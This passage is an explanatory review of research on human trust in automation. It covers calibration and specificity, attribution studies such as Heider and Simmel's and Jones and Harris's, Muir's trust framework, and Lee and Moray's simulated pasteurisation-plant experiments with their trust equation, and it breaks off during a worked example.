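# Anthropomorphism and trust in machines, from Lee and Moray's automation experiments to conversational AI

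## Trust, calibration, anthropomorphism and the correspondence bias

Research on trust in automation studies the attitude people take towards machines that do part of their work, and whether that attitude fits what the machines can do. It belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. Automation here means any technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities such as intention, feeling or character to something that is not human. It became part of the topic because researchers explained trust in machines with theories about trust between people, and because many newer machines speak or have names or faces.

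People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See's 2004 research review, *Trust in automation*, gives an example of each. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers, and the mills lost some of the benefit the controllers offered. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley had called such failures misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would help.

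Neither case alone proves that trust was the cause. A crew can fail to intervene because nobody is looking at the right instrument, and an operator may avoid a controller because it is awkward to set up. Trust can explain what people do with a machine only if it is defined separately from what they do.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Under this definition, trust applies only when a person depends on the agent for a goal and has something to lose.

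Earlier writers had used "trust" to mean different things. Some meant an expectation, for instance that one can rely on another person's word. Others meant a willingness to act, as in the most widely used definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor that party. A few meant the state of being at risk. Lee and See sort these meanings out with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Suppose an operator believes that a pump controller has kept the flow steady all week. This belief supports a favourable attitude towards the controller, which is trust. She then intends to leave the pump on automatic and does so, and that behaviour is reliance.

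Operators who trust an automatic controller may still not use it, because they have no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Their choice also depends on confidence in their own skill. People who are sure of their manual control and have little trust in the system tend to work manually, while people with little confidence in themselves lean towards the automatic controller. Two operators with the same trust can therefore behave differently. In an experiment, a rating scale measures trust and a record of switch positions measures reliance, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

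Reliance also affects trust in return. An operator who never switches a controller on sees little of how it performs, so her trust has little chance to grow. Small differences at the start can become large ones for this reason, with one person using the automation, seeing it work and trusting it more, and another staying with manual control. (Lee and See treat reliance as a matter of on or off for simplicity. Real systems have many modes, and people often rely on them by degrees.)

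### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the automation's capability. Overtrust is trust above that capability and can lead to misuse; distrust is trust below it and can lead to disuse. As a simplified example, suppose a controller handles 90 of every 100 disturbances correctly. An operator who expects 90 successes has calibrated trust, one who expects 99 overtrusts the controller, and one who expects 60 distrusts it.

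Resolution is how precisely trust separates different levels of capability. Suppose three controllers succeed 50, 70 and 90 percent of the time, and an operator expects 68, 70 and 72 percent. His average expectation is exactly right, but his trust varies by only 4 points where capability varies by 40. He will use the worst controller too much and the best one too little. A colleague who expects 60, 80 and 100 percent has good resolution and poor calibration, because she spaces the controllers correctly but rates each one 10 points too high.

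Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. Functional specificity concerns the parts. If a system regulates temperature correctly 98 percent of the time and raises correct alarms 62 percent of the time, its average over the two functions is 80 percent. An operator who expects 80 percent from both is right on average, but trusts the alarms 18 points too much and the temperature control 18 points too little. Temporal specificity concerns time and circumstances. If a navigation aid is right 99 percent of the time in clear weather and 70 percent in fog, and one day in ten is foggy, it is right about 96 percent of the time overall. A navigator who expects 96 percent every day is about right over a year, but 26 points too high in fog.

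If trust was what kept the crew of the Royal Majesty from intervening, that trust had low temporal specificity. It may have suited the navigation system while the system worked, but it did not fall when the system malfunctioned.

All three measures compare trust with what the machine does. But people also base their trust on things other than a machine's record. Lee and See note that people may attribute intentions and motives to automation as it becomes more sophisticated and gains human characteristics such as speech. Psychologists had studied this kind of attribution for decades before anyone applied the idea to automation, and the best-known early experiment used only pieces of cardboard.

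### Describing in human terms and believing in a mind

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. The researchers made the film by moving cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures.

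They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. All the others described the shapes as living beings, two as birds and the rest as people. Nineteen told a connected story, commonly one about two men and a woman. A second group of 36 were told to treat the shapes as persons, so their answers cannot show that people do this unprompted. But their descriptions agreed closely, with 35 of the 36 using words such as aggressive, quarrelsome, mean or villain for the large triangle. A third group of 44 received the same instruction but saw the film in reverse, and their stories varied much more.

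Heider and Simmel traced these readings to features of the movement. When the large triangle reaches the small one and stops, and the small one immediately moves off in the same direction, viewers see a blow. When one shape follows another without touching it, viewers can see chasing or leading, depending on which shape they take to be the origin of the movement, and the rest of the story usually settles that. No viewer thought that the door pushed a triangle, although the two moved together, because the door never moved by itself and the triangles did. Once viewers had identified the origin of a movement, they attributed a motive to it. Seeing a chase, for example, involves seeing one shape as wanting to catch another. Viewers can then connect a series of separate movements through a single, constant motive.

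Heider and Simmel's 1944 results do not show that people who describe moving shapes in terms of motives believe the shapes have minds. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, a popular account of similar displays, goes further and concludes that viewers who see one circle as wanting to catch another attribute minds to the circles. Heider and Simmel themselves used words like "fight" and "chase" in their list of scenes, although they did not think the cardboard shapes had motives. They explained that a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated and hard to understand. One of their most inventive viewers was evidently joking when she apologised for not having caught the exact conversation between the triangles.

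Researchers therefore need to separate describing a machine in human terms from believing that it has a mind. An operator who says that a controller "wants" to run hot may mean only that it tends to overshoot its target, while another who uses the same words may believe that the machine is trying to do something. A questionnaire about how honest or friendly a machine seems would not by itself distinguish the two operators. Better evidence comes from what people then expect of the machine, or from what they do differently because of the human description.

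Viewers in Heider and Simmel's 1944 study almost always described the large triangle as an aggressive bully, even when they thought the smaller shapes had provoked it, as a few did. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the way the triangle fights, because it keeps hitting the small triangle until its opponent stands motionless against the wall. If they were right, the viewers had some grounds for their judgment. The film could not show whether people would still attribute behaviour to character when the circumstances fully explained it.

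### The Castro essays

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, created such circumstances with human writers. They were testing a theory that observers reason soundly, learning most about a person from an act that is both unexpected and freely chosen, and little from one that someone else required. In the first experiment, 51 students at Duke University read an essay of about 200 words on Fidel Castro's Cuba, which the experimenter presented as another student's exam answer. The exam question either let the writer choose a side or assigned one. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). A second experiment presented the essay as a draft for a college debate, in which the team's adviser had either assigned the side or let the debater choose.

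| Experiment | Writer's side | Rating after pro-Castro essay | Rating after anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answer | Chosen | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Exam answer | Assigned | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |
| Debate draft | Chosen | 57.67 | 22.89 | 34.78 |
| Debate draft | Assigned | 41.33 | 23.74 | 17.59 |

The gaps in the assigned rows are the important result. If an adviser picks the side, the side reflects the adviser's decision and not the writer's opinion. A reader who reasoned this way would give roughly the same estimate after either essay, presumably close to what they assumed about students in general. Readers took the assignment into account only partly, since it cut the gap by about half in both experiments.

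Inattention does not explain this. In the debate experiment, readers of the assigned pro-Castro essay gave the writer's freedom of choice an average rating of 2.08, where 7 meant complete freedom. Some participants first had to write an essay on an assigned side, which should have reminded them how little such an essay reveals, but their ratings did not differ systematically. In another comparison, some readers saw a balanced essay by a writer told to attack Castro. Failing to attack when told to is a fairly good sign of sympathy, yet these readers judged the writer no more favourable to Castro than others judged a writer who had defended him as instructed.

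Readers disagreed a good deal, which the average ratings don't show. In the exam experiment, the ratings after an assigned pro-Castro essay had a variance of 147.65, and the next largest variance in any condition was 17.55. Some readers discounted the essay almost completely because it was assigned, and others hardly discounted it at all. The bias is thus a group tendency that not every person shows.

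A serious objection is that an assigned essay may still carry some information. A debater who hated the task could have refused it, and the writer still had to find and arrange the arguments. Someone who argues well for Castro at short notice may know the case for him unusually well, perhaps because they sympathize with him. Jones and Harris raised this possibility themselves, and in a third experiment they used tape-recorded speeches about racial segregation in which the speaker received a list of ready-made arguments. The gap persisted. For a speaker from the North, it was about 30 points on a scale from 15 to 105 when the side was assigned and about 52 points when the speaker chose it. But the speaker was free to depart from the list, and Jones and Harris accepted that the gap should vanish if a person merely read out a finished text under strong constraint. They concluded that observers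 give a constraint less weight than a rational analysis would. It is hard to say how much less, because nobody knows how much an assigned speech ought to reveal.

Other researchers replicated the finding dozens of times in the decade after the original experiments. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) quote Jones, who in 1990 called it "a candidate for the most robust and repeatable finding in social psychology", though he was not a neutral judge. Researchers have agreed much less about why it happens.

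### Four causes

*The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) defines the bias as the tendency to infer a person's unique and enduring dispositions, such as attitudes or traits, from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. Observers who do this break the discounting principle, the principle that one should not attribute an effect to one cause when another plausible cause is also present. For example, a balloon that rises on a windy day need not contain helium, because the wind may have lifted it.

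Gilbert and Malone argue that a mistake at any of four steps can produce the correspondence bias. To judge an act properly, an observer must notice the situation, know how people usually behave in it, perceive the act accurately, and then infer a disposition only if the act differs from what the situation would lead them to expect.

Observers are often unaware of the situation. In one experiment, Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz randomly assigned people to be quizmaster or contestant in a mock game show. The quizmasters wrote questions from their own obscure knowledge, and the contestants typically failed to answer them. Observers did not appreciate how strongly the roles favoured the quizmasters, so they concluded that the quizmasters were brighter. Even observers who are aware of the situation may not see it as the actor does, and social pressure depends on how the actor sees it. A senator who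 gives a speech for abortion rights to a women's organisation may only be pleasing her audience. If she mistakenly believes that she is addressing Catholic priests, the same speech is good evidence that she means what she says.

Observers can also know about the situation but misjudge how strongly it affects behavior. When Sherman asked students whether they would agree to write an essay against their own opinion, nearly three quarters predicted that they would not. In practice, people comply at very high rates when an experimenter asks them to. A reader who thinks a real opponent of Castro would have refused the assignment will treat compliance as a sign of support for him.

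Inflated categorisation is less obvious, because knowing the situation makes the judgment worse. Snyder and Frankel showed people a silent film of a woman being interviewed and told them the topic was either politics or sex. Viewers who learned the topic after the film allowed for it and judged her a less anxious person if the topic was sex. Viewers who learned beforehand that the topic was sex expected her to be anxious, saw a great deal of anxiety in her ambiguous behaviour, and judged her a more anxious person. They also allowed for the topic, but they started from an impression that it had already exaggerated.

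The remaining cause, incomplete correction, depends on mental effort. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull proposed that people first infer a disposition, quickly and with little effort, and then correct for the situation, which takes attention. They showed observers a silent video of a nervous woman, with subtitles giving her topics of conversation. Some topics were embarrassing, such as her sexual fantasies, and some were ordinary, such as her hobbies. Observers with nothing else to do took the topic into account. Others had to memorise the list of topics while they watched, and they judged the woman to be an anxious person whichever topics she had, even though they had those topics in memory. A later paper, *Correspondence Bias*, reports that making information about the situation easier to process reduces the bias in the people most prone to it, which fits this account.

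The order of the steps can vary, though. Krull found that observers who want to understand the situation, and not the person, infer something about the situation first and then correct for the person. The observer's goal therefore affects which error is likely.

Many psychologists would also attribute the correspondence bias to salience, since a person who acts is more noticeable than the surroundings. Edwards and Edwards, in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots* (2022), list salience among the standard explanations. Gilbert and Malone had rejected it as a separate cause. They argue that behaviour is the effect to be explained, and that a conspicuous effect is no reason to prefer one cause over another. Vomiting is a conspicuous symptom, for example, but that does not lead a doctor to blame a virus rather than a bacterium. They also found that the experiments usually cited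 for salience relied on a flawed measure and mostly did not produce the predicted differences. Their objection still allows salience to contribute indirectly, by keeping observers from noticing the situation.

### The fundamental attribution error

Writers often use "correspondence bias" and "fundamental attribution error" interchangeably. Lee Ross introduced the latter term in 1977 for a general tendency to underestimate the power of situations. Edwards and Edwards, whose experiment has a robot deliver an assigned speech, explain that the correspondence bias is the narrower tendency to infer a disposition that matches the behaviour one has observed.

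Each can occur without the other. The observers who memorised the woman's topics could go wrong without underestimating the effect of an embarrassing conversation, because they failed to apply what they knew. Gilbert and Malone also describe the reverse case, using Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter ordered participants to give another person electric shocks. Observers typically underestimate how many participants obeyed. They can therefore be expected to think that the few who refused did what anyone would do, and so to infer too little about character, missing a disposition that was probably real. People sometimes overestimate situations as well. In a study by Strickland, participants attributed too much of a worker's honest performance to a supervisor's watchfulness.

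Social psychologists deliberately choose situations whose power will surprise people, so these experiments show that the bias can occur but do not measure how often it does in daily life. The narrower concept is still easier to test on machines. The test requires only an act that outside instructions fully explain and a rating of the attitude or trait that people infer from the act.

### Two meanings of transfer

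"Transfer" from people to machines can mean that researchers use concepts developed for trust between people to explain trust in automation. These concepts include the bases of trust that Lee and Moray called performance, process and purpose. The term can also mean that users respond to a machine out of habit as they would to a person, for example by inferring good intentions from a polite voice.

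Lee and See defend applying theories of trust between people to automation, but they set limits. Trust between people rests heavily on loyalty, benevolence and shared values, which presuppose intentions, and automation has none. A machine does embody its designers' intentions, so a user can still ask what it is for. Trust between people is also mutual, in that each person knows the other is forming a judgment and may act well in order to be trusted, which an autopilot does not do. Finally, people often read what a machine is for before they have any experience of its performance, whereas trust in close personal relationships often starts from experience of what the other person does.

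Either kind of transfer could succeed without the other. If people keep track of a pump's failures in much the same way as a colleague's, a theory of interpersonal trust might predict very well when operators switch a controller off, even if no operator thinks of the pump as a person. Users might also treat a talking machine as a person in many respects while the theory predicts their reliance on it badly. A correlation between trust ratings and use of the automation supports the theory, but to show that users carry over a habit, an experimenter has to hold the machine's performance constant, change only its human-like features, and find that trust changes too.

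## 1983–1994: a theory of trust between people is applied to machines

Human factors researchers turned to theories of trust between people while automation was changing the operator's job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) reports that operators in more and more jobs had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge (1983) listed the operator's remaining tasks as checking that the automatic system was working correctly and, if it was not, calling a more experienced colleague or taking over. Taking over required the manual skill to steady the process and enough understanding to diagnose the fault.

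This kind of work, in which a person monitors automation and decides when to take over, is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to an analogy with managing staff, so machines were compared with subordinates before anyone had a theory of trust in machines. A manager gives general directions, and the staff translate them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Similarly, an operator might set a target flow, leave the computer to adjust the pump, and read one number on a display instead of a dozen instruments. Neither the manager nor the operator can follow every detail, so both must decide how much to check.

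Sheridan and Hennessy's volume came out of a workshop in Florida in February 1983, where nine specialists spent two days discussing how to study supervisory control. They argued that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy a system appears, whether or not it deserves trust. Operators who doubt that the automatic controls will carry out a command may spend a lot of extra time checking them, and beyond some point they will prefer to do the job by hand. The group expected novices to distrust a new system, but also cited a 1982 finding by Wood that fairly inexperienced operators may hand a task to a computer even when they could easily see that they do it better and faster themselves. The group had no account that explained both too much trust and too little, so they called for research towards a theory of trust in supervisory control. They suggested only that trust partly reflects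 "statistical confidence in what a system element will do" and the expected consequences.

Researchers could have developed that suggestion without any theory of human relationships. In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) recalls seven attributes that he proposed in one of the earliest papers on the subject, which dealt with military command and control. Five were properties of the automation: statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability and "explication of intent". The other two, familiarity and dependence, described the user. Explication of intent meant only that the automation shows the user what it will do next, so it did not require the automation to have a motive.

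Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 field study of computerised workplaces, which described operators rejecting automatic controllers in paper mills, also examined how operators came to trust new technology. As Lee and See summarise it, trust depended at first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on a leap of faith. Zuboff also found more trust and acceptance among groups of operators who had already worked with computer systems, though a field study cannot easily separate the effect of trust on use from the effect of use on trust. Statistical confidence alone does not describe a leap of faith well, because such a leap goes beyond the available evidence, but theories of trust between people already included faith.

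### Barber's expectations and the stages of trust in couples

The sociologist Bernard Barber published his account of trust in 1983. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, explains that Barber treated trust as a set of expectations and distinguished three kinds:

- Persistence is the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue. People expect physical laws to hold tomorrow, for example, and expect others to go on behaving decently.
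- Technical competence is the expectation that people will perform their roles well, as when a patient expects a surgeon to operate skilfully.
- Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that people will meet their duty, in certain situations, to put someone else's interests before their own.

Barber's scheme separates judgments of competence from judgments of responsibility. A patient may be sure that a surgeon is highly skilled and still suspect that she recommends operations for the fee. The scheme does not describe how either judgment develops as people get to know each other.

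In 1985, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed a theory of how trust develops in close relationships, such as those between romantic partners. They proposed that it begins with predictability. For instance, a woman notices that her partner has always phoned when he was going to be late, and she expects him to do so again. The next stage is dependability, when she concludes that he is considerate. Lee explains that she now trusts the man himself rather than his specific actions. The last stage is faith, an emotional security about situations for which the past offers no guide. If she has never been seriously ill, she has no direct evidence of how he would treat her if she were, but she feels sure of him anyway.

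Trust develops in this order because a person needs to see some consistent behaviour before judging a partner's character, and needs some view of that character before feeling secure about an unknown future.

### Muir's table

Bonnie Muir combined the two theories in papers published in 1987 and 1994. She used Barber's expectations as the rows of a table and the stages from Rempel and his colleagues as the columns. The version below, adapted from Lee's reproduction, shows only the physical part of the persistence row.

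| What a person expects | Predictability of acts | Dependability of dispositions | Faith in motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (physical order) | Events follow natural laws | Nature is lawful | Natural laws will stay the same |
| Technical competence | The machine behaves predictably | The machine is dependable by nature | The machine will go on being dependable |
| Fiduciary responsibility | The machine consistently behaves responsibly | The machine is responsible by nature | The machine will go on being responsible |

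An operator supervising a pump controller can illustrate the competence row. She has seen the flow return to its target within half a minute of every small disturbance this week, so she finds the controller predictable and expects the same after the next one. When she comes to regard it as dependable, she also expects it to cope with somewhat different disturbances. She shows faith if she leaves it on automatic when the plant switches to a thicker liquid that the controller has never handled.

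The responsibility row is much harder to fill in, because it is not clear what a pump controller would have to do to be responsible by nature, beyond doing its job well, which already belongs under competence. Muir still applied moral language directly to machines. In the persistence row's entry on the moral order, she listed humans and computers together as acting "decently" and being "good" by nature.

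Muir also refined Barber's idea of competence, using a model by Jens Rasmussen, one of the nine workshop participants. Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is close to automatic control. In rule-based behaviour, familiar conditions trigger a set sequence of actions. Knowledge-based behaviour involves assessing a situation against one's goals and weighing strategies. These distinctions are useful for describing machines because a machine's competence is often narrow. A pump controller may correct small changes in flow better than any person but be unable to decide what to do about a burst pipe.

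Muir predicted that trust in an unfamiliar machine would grow in the same order as trust within couples, from predictability to dependability to faith, but the milk plant experiments later found the reverse. The competence row was better supported. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

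Even without an experiment, there was some reason to doubt that the order would carry over from couples to machines. Couples usually have time to observe each other before much depends on their trust, but a new operator may have to decide on her first shift whether to leave a pump on automatic. With no record to go on, she can rely only on what colleagues or the manual have told her, or on a general belief that such machines work.

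### Performance, process and purpose

John Lee and Neville Moray, who had also attended the workshop, proposed three bases of trust in automation in 1992. According to Lee's 2020 account, they adapted Muir's framework, with performance corresponding to predictability, process to dependability and purpose to faith. (Their paper appeared before Muir's full model did, because she published it some years after doing the work.)

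Lee and See define performance as what the automation does now and has done in the past. Process is how it operates, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers developed it and whether people are using it as intended.

Suppose the pump controller feeds water to a boiler. Its performance is its record, such as keeping the flow within 2 percent of the target for a month. Its process is how it does this. It might measure the flow every second and change the pump's speed in proportion to the error, which works well for gradual changes but badly when a valve closes suddenly. Its purpose might be to supply the boiler during normal running. If the designers never meant it for start-up, an operator who knows this has a reason to take manual control then, even if the controller's record is excellent.

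People also reason from one basis to another, according to Lee and See. An operator who sees the flow overshoot after every sudden change may infer something about the control method, and one who knows what the controller is for can guess how it probably works. Lee and See argue that trust declines when such inferences conflict with each other or with what the operator observes. They also think trust is steadier when it has several bases. If the operator has only the month's good record, one bad day may greatly reduce her trust. If she also knows that the controller handles sudden changes badly, and that a valve slammed shut that day, she can explain the failure and continue to trust the controller for gradual changes. Much of their support for these points comes from research on people, including a study by Gabarro that found trust in managers declined particularly when their actions did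 not match their stated intentions.

Lee and See supported the three bases with a table of 14 earlier accounts of trust, of which only Zuboff's concerned machines. The table shows that the scheme can accommodate a lot of earlier thinking about trust between people, but this is weak evidence that operators judge machines in three ways. Five of the 14 accounts have no entry under process and distinguish only between ability and motive, or something close to it.

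The boundaries between the bases of trust are also uncertain. Lee and See include predictability in their definition of performance, but list it under process when classifying a 1967 account by Jennings. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe three-stage definitions of trust in which understanding a system and predicting its behaviour both belong to the first stage, whereas Zuboff's sequence puts understanding second. When experimenters ask operators how predictable a machine is, the answers may therefore reflect the operators' view of its record or of its inner workings.

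Muir's model also differs from Lee and See's in separating what people expect of a machine from their grounds for expecting it, so an operator could have faith in a pump's competence. Lee and See put Barber's expectations and the stages from Rempel and his colleagues on the same three-part scale, where competence counts as performance and faith counts as purpose. Their scheme is simpler, but it has no obvious place for an operator who trusts the pump with a new liquid merely because she thinks it is a good pump.

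### Trust in the agent and trust in its actions

The claim that people weigh a machine's characteristics more heavily than its behaviour has roots in this work, particularly in the idea of process. Lee and See write that process involves shifting attention from specific behaviours to qualities that people attribute to an agent, so "trust is in the agent and not in the specific actions of the agent".

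In the research on couples, dependability meant trusting the partner rather than particular things the partner had done. The idea changed somewhat when Muir applied it to machines. In Lee's paraphrase, dependability became reliance on the capability of the entire machine rather than its specific components. But the distinction between a machine and its parts is different from the distinction between character and actions. An operator can conclude that a pump, its motor and its flow gauge work well together without attributing any character to them. Lee and See's wording is closer to the original idea.

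Suppose two operators have watched a controller deal successfully with 30 disturbances. One expects it to deal with the next because it has dealt with the last 30. The other has concluded that the controller is steady, and now trusts it for that reason. Lee and See's account of process describes the second operator. They add that people draw such conclusions from the agent's performance, so the record still matters to her as evidence that the controller is steady.

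The two operators may behave identically as long as the controller works. Suppose it then fails in five of the next ten disturbances. If the second operator's trust falls as fast as the first's, her belief in its steadiness was just a summary of its record. If she continues to trust it because she thinks the machine is steady and the failures are temporary, she is giving more weight to a characteristic than to behaviour. Lee and See's statement does not predict which of these will happen. It is a theoretical description of one basis of trust, and they cite no experiment for it. Testing the stronger claim would require a situation in which the characteristic and the record justify different levels of trust.

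The second operator may also have called the machine steady too soon. If all 30 disturbances were mild, an ordinary controller would have handled them too, and her conclusion would be an error similar to the correspondence bias.

Trust based on process need not involve this mistake, however. For automation, Lee and See describe process as the algorithms that govern the machine, and they expect operators to trust algorithms that they understand and that seem suited to the task. An operator who has studied the control method may know that the controller will fail when a valve slams shut, even if this has never happened. Her trust rests on more than the machine's past performance and may be better calibrated as a result. "Characteristics" can therefore mean either a mechanism that someone understands or an imagined temperament, and evidence that people rely on one does not show that they rely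 on the other.

### Motives and designers

The obvious objection to the borrowed theory is that faith in couples is largely faith in the partner's motives, and a pump has no motives. This is hardly a problem in the competence row of Muir's table, where faith means only the belief that the machine will go on being dependable. An operator can believe this without supposing that the machine wants anything.

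Lee and See replace motive with the designer's intent, and say that whether operators consider it will often depend on whether anyone has told them what it is. Sheridan and Hennessy had earlier reported Goodstein's 1982 proposal to give operators ready access to information about why designers had built equipment and procedures as they did. In an emergency, this information could help operators judge whether to change a procedure or override an interlock, a device that blocks unsafe actions.

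A designer's purpose is still a poor substitute for a partner's goodwill. The designer's good intentions offer the least assurance in situations nobody foresaw, which is when faith matters most. A caring partner will notice what has changed and respond, but the designer of a pump controller has usually finished work long before the emergency. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a system can also behave in ways its designer did not anticipate, even in normal operation.

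The designer's priorities may also differ from the operator's. A controller may shut down a pump with overheating bearings because the designer wanted to protect the pump, even when the operator would sacrifice it to keep water in the boiler. Barber's fiduciary responsibility applies here to the people who chose that priority, so an operator who trusts the controller's purpose is partly trusting them.

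Sheridan has more recently argued that trust in automation will become more like trust in another person as the automation becomes more intelligent, though he says this idea still needs data. He applies moral terms such as care, fairness and loyalty to machines, but mostly defines them by function. For example, he measures loyalty by how far a system records its dealings with each user and adapts to that person's style of supervision. A designer could build such a system without giving it motives.

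## 1989–1996: the simulated milk plant experiments and their replication

To study trust in machines, researchers needed a machine whose capability they could set exactly and operators who had something to lose by misjudging it. Muir, Lee and Moray all used a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant. Muir ran her experiments in about 1989, but she and Moray didn't publish them until 1996, after two papers by Lee and Moray.

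### The plant, the faults and the questions

Jieun Lee, a different researcher from John Lee, rebuilt Muir's version of the plant at the University of Tsukuba for her 2020 thesis. Raw milk enters a main vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. A three-way valve then sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat, discards hotter milk because it has burned, and returns cooler milk to the main vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry, which would shut the plant down.

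The operator heats the milk by hand, adjusting the flow and temperature of the steam. To control the pump, the operator can type in a target flow or switch to an automatic mode that matches the pump to the rate at which milk enters the system. Heating and pumping affect each other because milk that moves faster spends less time in the heater. An operator who raises the flow without adding steam may just send the milk round again.

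John Lee and Moray gave their operators three automatic controllers. (One review describes the product in their version as orange juice, which makes no difference to the results.)

Muir and Moray introduced faults into the pump's control, its display, or both. The pump could deliver exactly the flow the operator asked for, deliver a constant amount too much, or vary at random around the target. The display could be accurate, off by a constant amount, or off by a random amount. In the Tsukuba version, the constant error was 10 percent and the random error had a standard deviation of 2 percent of the target. The three kinds of control and three kinds of display combined to give nine versions of the plant.

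After each run, the operators marked their answers to a set of questions on a line 100 millimetres long, from "not at all" to "extremely high". The main ones, as Jieun Lee adapted them from Muir and Moray, were these:

| Rating | What the operator judged |
|---|---|
| Predictability | How well one can predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment |
| Dependability | How far one can count on the pump to do its job |
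| Faith | How well the pump will cope with other states of the system in the future |
| Competence | How properly the pump performs its function and produces the requested flow |
| Responsibility | How well the pump does the task it was designed for and maintains the system's volume |
| Overall trust | How far one trusts the pump |

In her theory, Muir had described machines as responsible by nature, but the question about responsibility has no moral content. An operator could give the pump the highest rating for responsibility while thinking of it only as equipment. The dependability question has a different weakness, because "counting on" a pump and "trusting" it mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech.

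### How trust fell and recovered

In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, inexperienced participants ran the plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. They also answered Muir's questions about predictability, dependability and faith, which Lee and Moray used to develop their own three bases of trust. During a fault, a subsystem's output differed from the operator's setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35 percent, and the size of the error fluctuated.

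Trust was lowest when a fault first appeared. If the fault continued, trust partly recovered but stayed below its earlier level. In his dissertation from this research, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) reports that the effects of both brief and continuing faults were spread over several trials.

Lee and Moray first tried ordinary regression, which predicted trust from the current trial's fault and output. It could not represent a delayed effect, so they fitted a time-series equation, often called the trust transfer function. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed, give its coefficients. With the products multiplied out and rounded, it reads:

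trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × current fault + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × current performance − 0.013 × previous performance

The equation also has a random term for influences the other variables leave out. "Previous" means one trial earlier. The fault variable is a code from 1 (a 15 percent fault) to 4 (a 35 percent fault). Performance is the plant's output as a percentage of its best possible output, so it depends on the operator's skill as well as the automation.

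The first term carries over a little more than half of the previous trial's trust. The second lowers trust immediately, by 2.96 points for the largest fault. The previous fault has a plus sign because the previous trust rating already includes the drop that fault caused, and the plus term reduces how much of that drop the equation carries forward. The minus sign on previous performance works the same way. A 10-point fall in output lowers trust by 0.62 points immediately and by about 0.22 points on the next trial.

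The table below shows the equation applied to two hypothetical faults of the largest size. For simplicity, output stays at 80 percent throughout and the absence of a fault counts as zero.

| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 5.1 |

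Most of the trust lost in the brief fault returns on the next trial, and the rest returns over several more. In the real experiment a fault could also reduce output, which would make the drop deeper and the recovery slower. Trust in the right-hand column never rises, although Lee and Moray's operators did regain some trust during continuing faults. In this equation, only better performance can raise trust while the fault is unchanged. The recovery would then have come from operators learning to run the plant around the fault, which improved output even though the subsystem was still faulty, so trust in this sense partly reflects how well the person and machine work together.

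Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding trials further back did not improve the equation's fit. A fault from four trials ago still has a small effect on operators' trust, because each trust rating already contains a share of the one before it.

The equation describes one set of data and does not extend far beyond it. If output stayed at 100 percent and no fault occurred, trust would settle at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10, according to the equation as Raeth and Reising give it. The fault codes also treat the step from a 15 to a 20 percent fault as equal to the step from 20 to 30 percent. When Raeth and Reising adapted the equation for fighter pilots, they coded complete failure as 5. Lee objected that, on his data, 5 would correspond to a fault of about 45 percent. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*,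 add that the model does not explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these quantities. Anyone who wants to use the equation elsewhere must first decide what counts as a fault and as performance there. Engineers still use it in new settings. *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2025) uses it for assembly work in which robots pass objects to people.

### A worked example of inertia

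A simpler equation shows what slow adjustment does to calibration. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe trust as a weighted average of previous trust and the operator's current belief about what the automation can do. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration, and they assume that the operator sees the controller's capability correctly on every trial:

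new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × current capability

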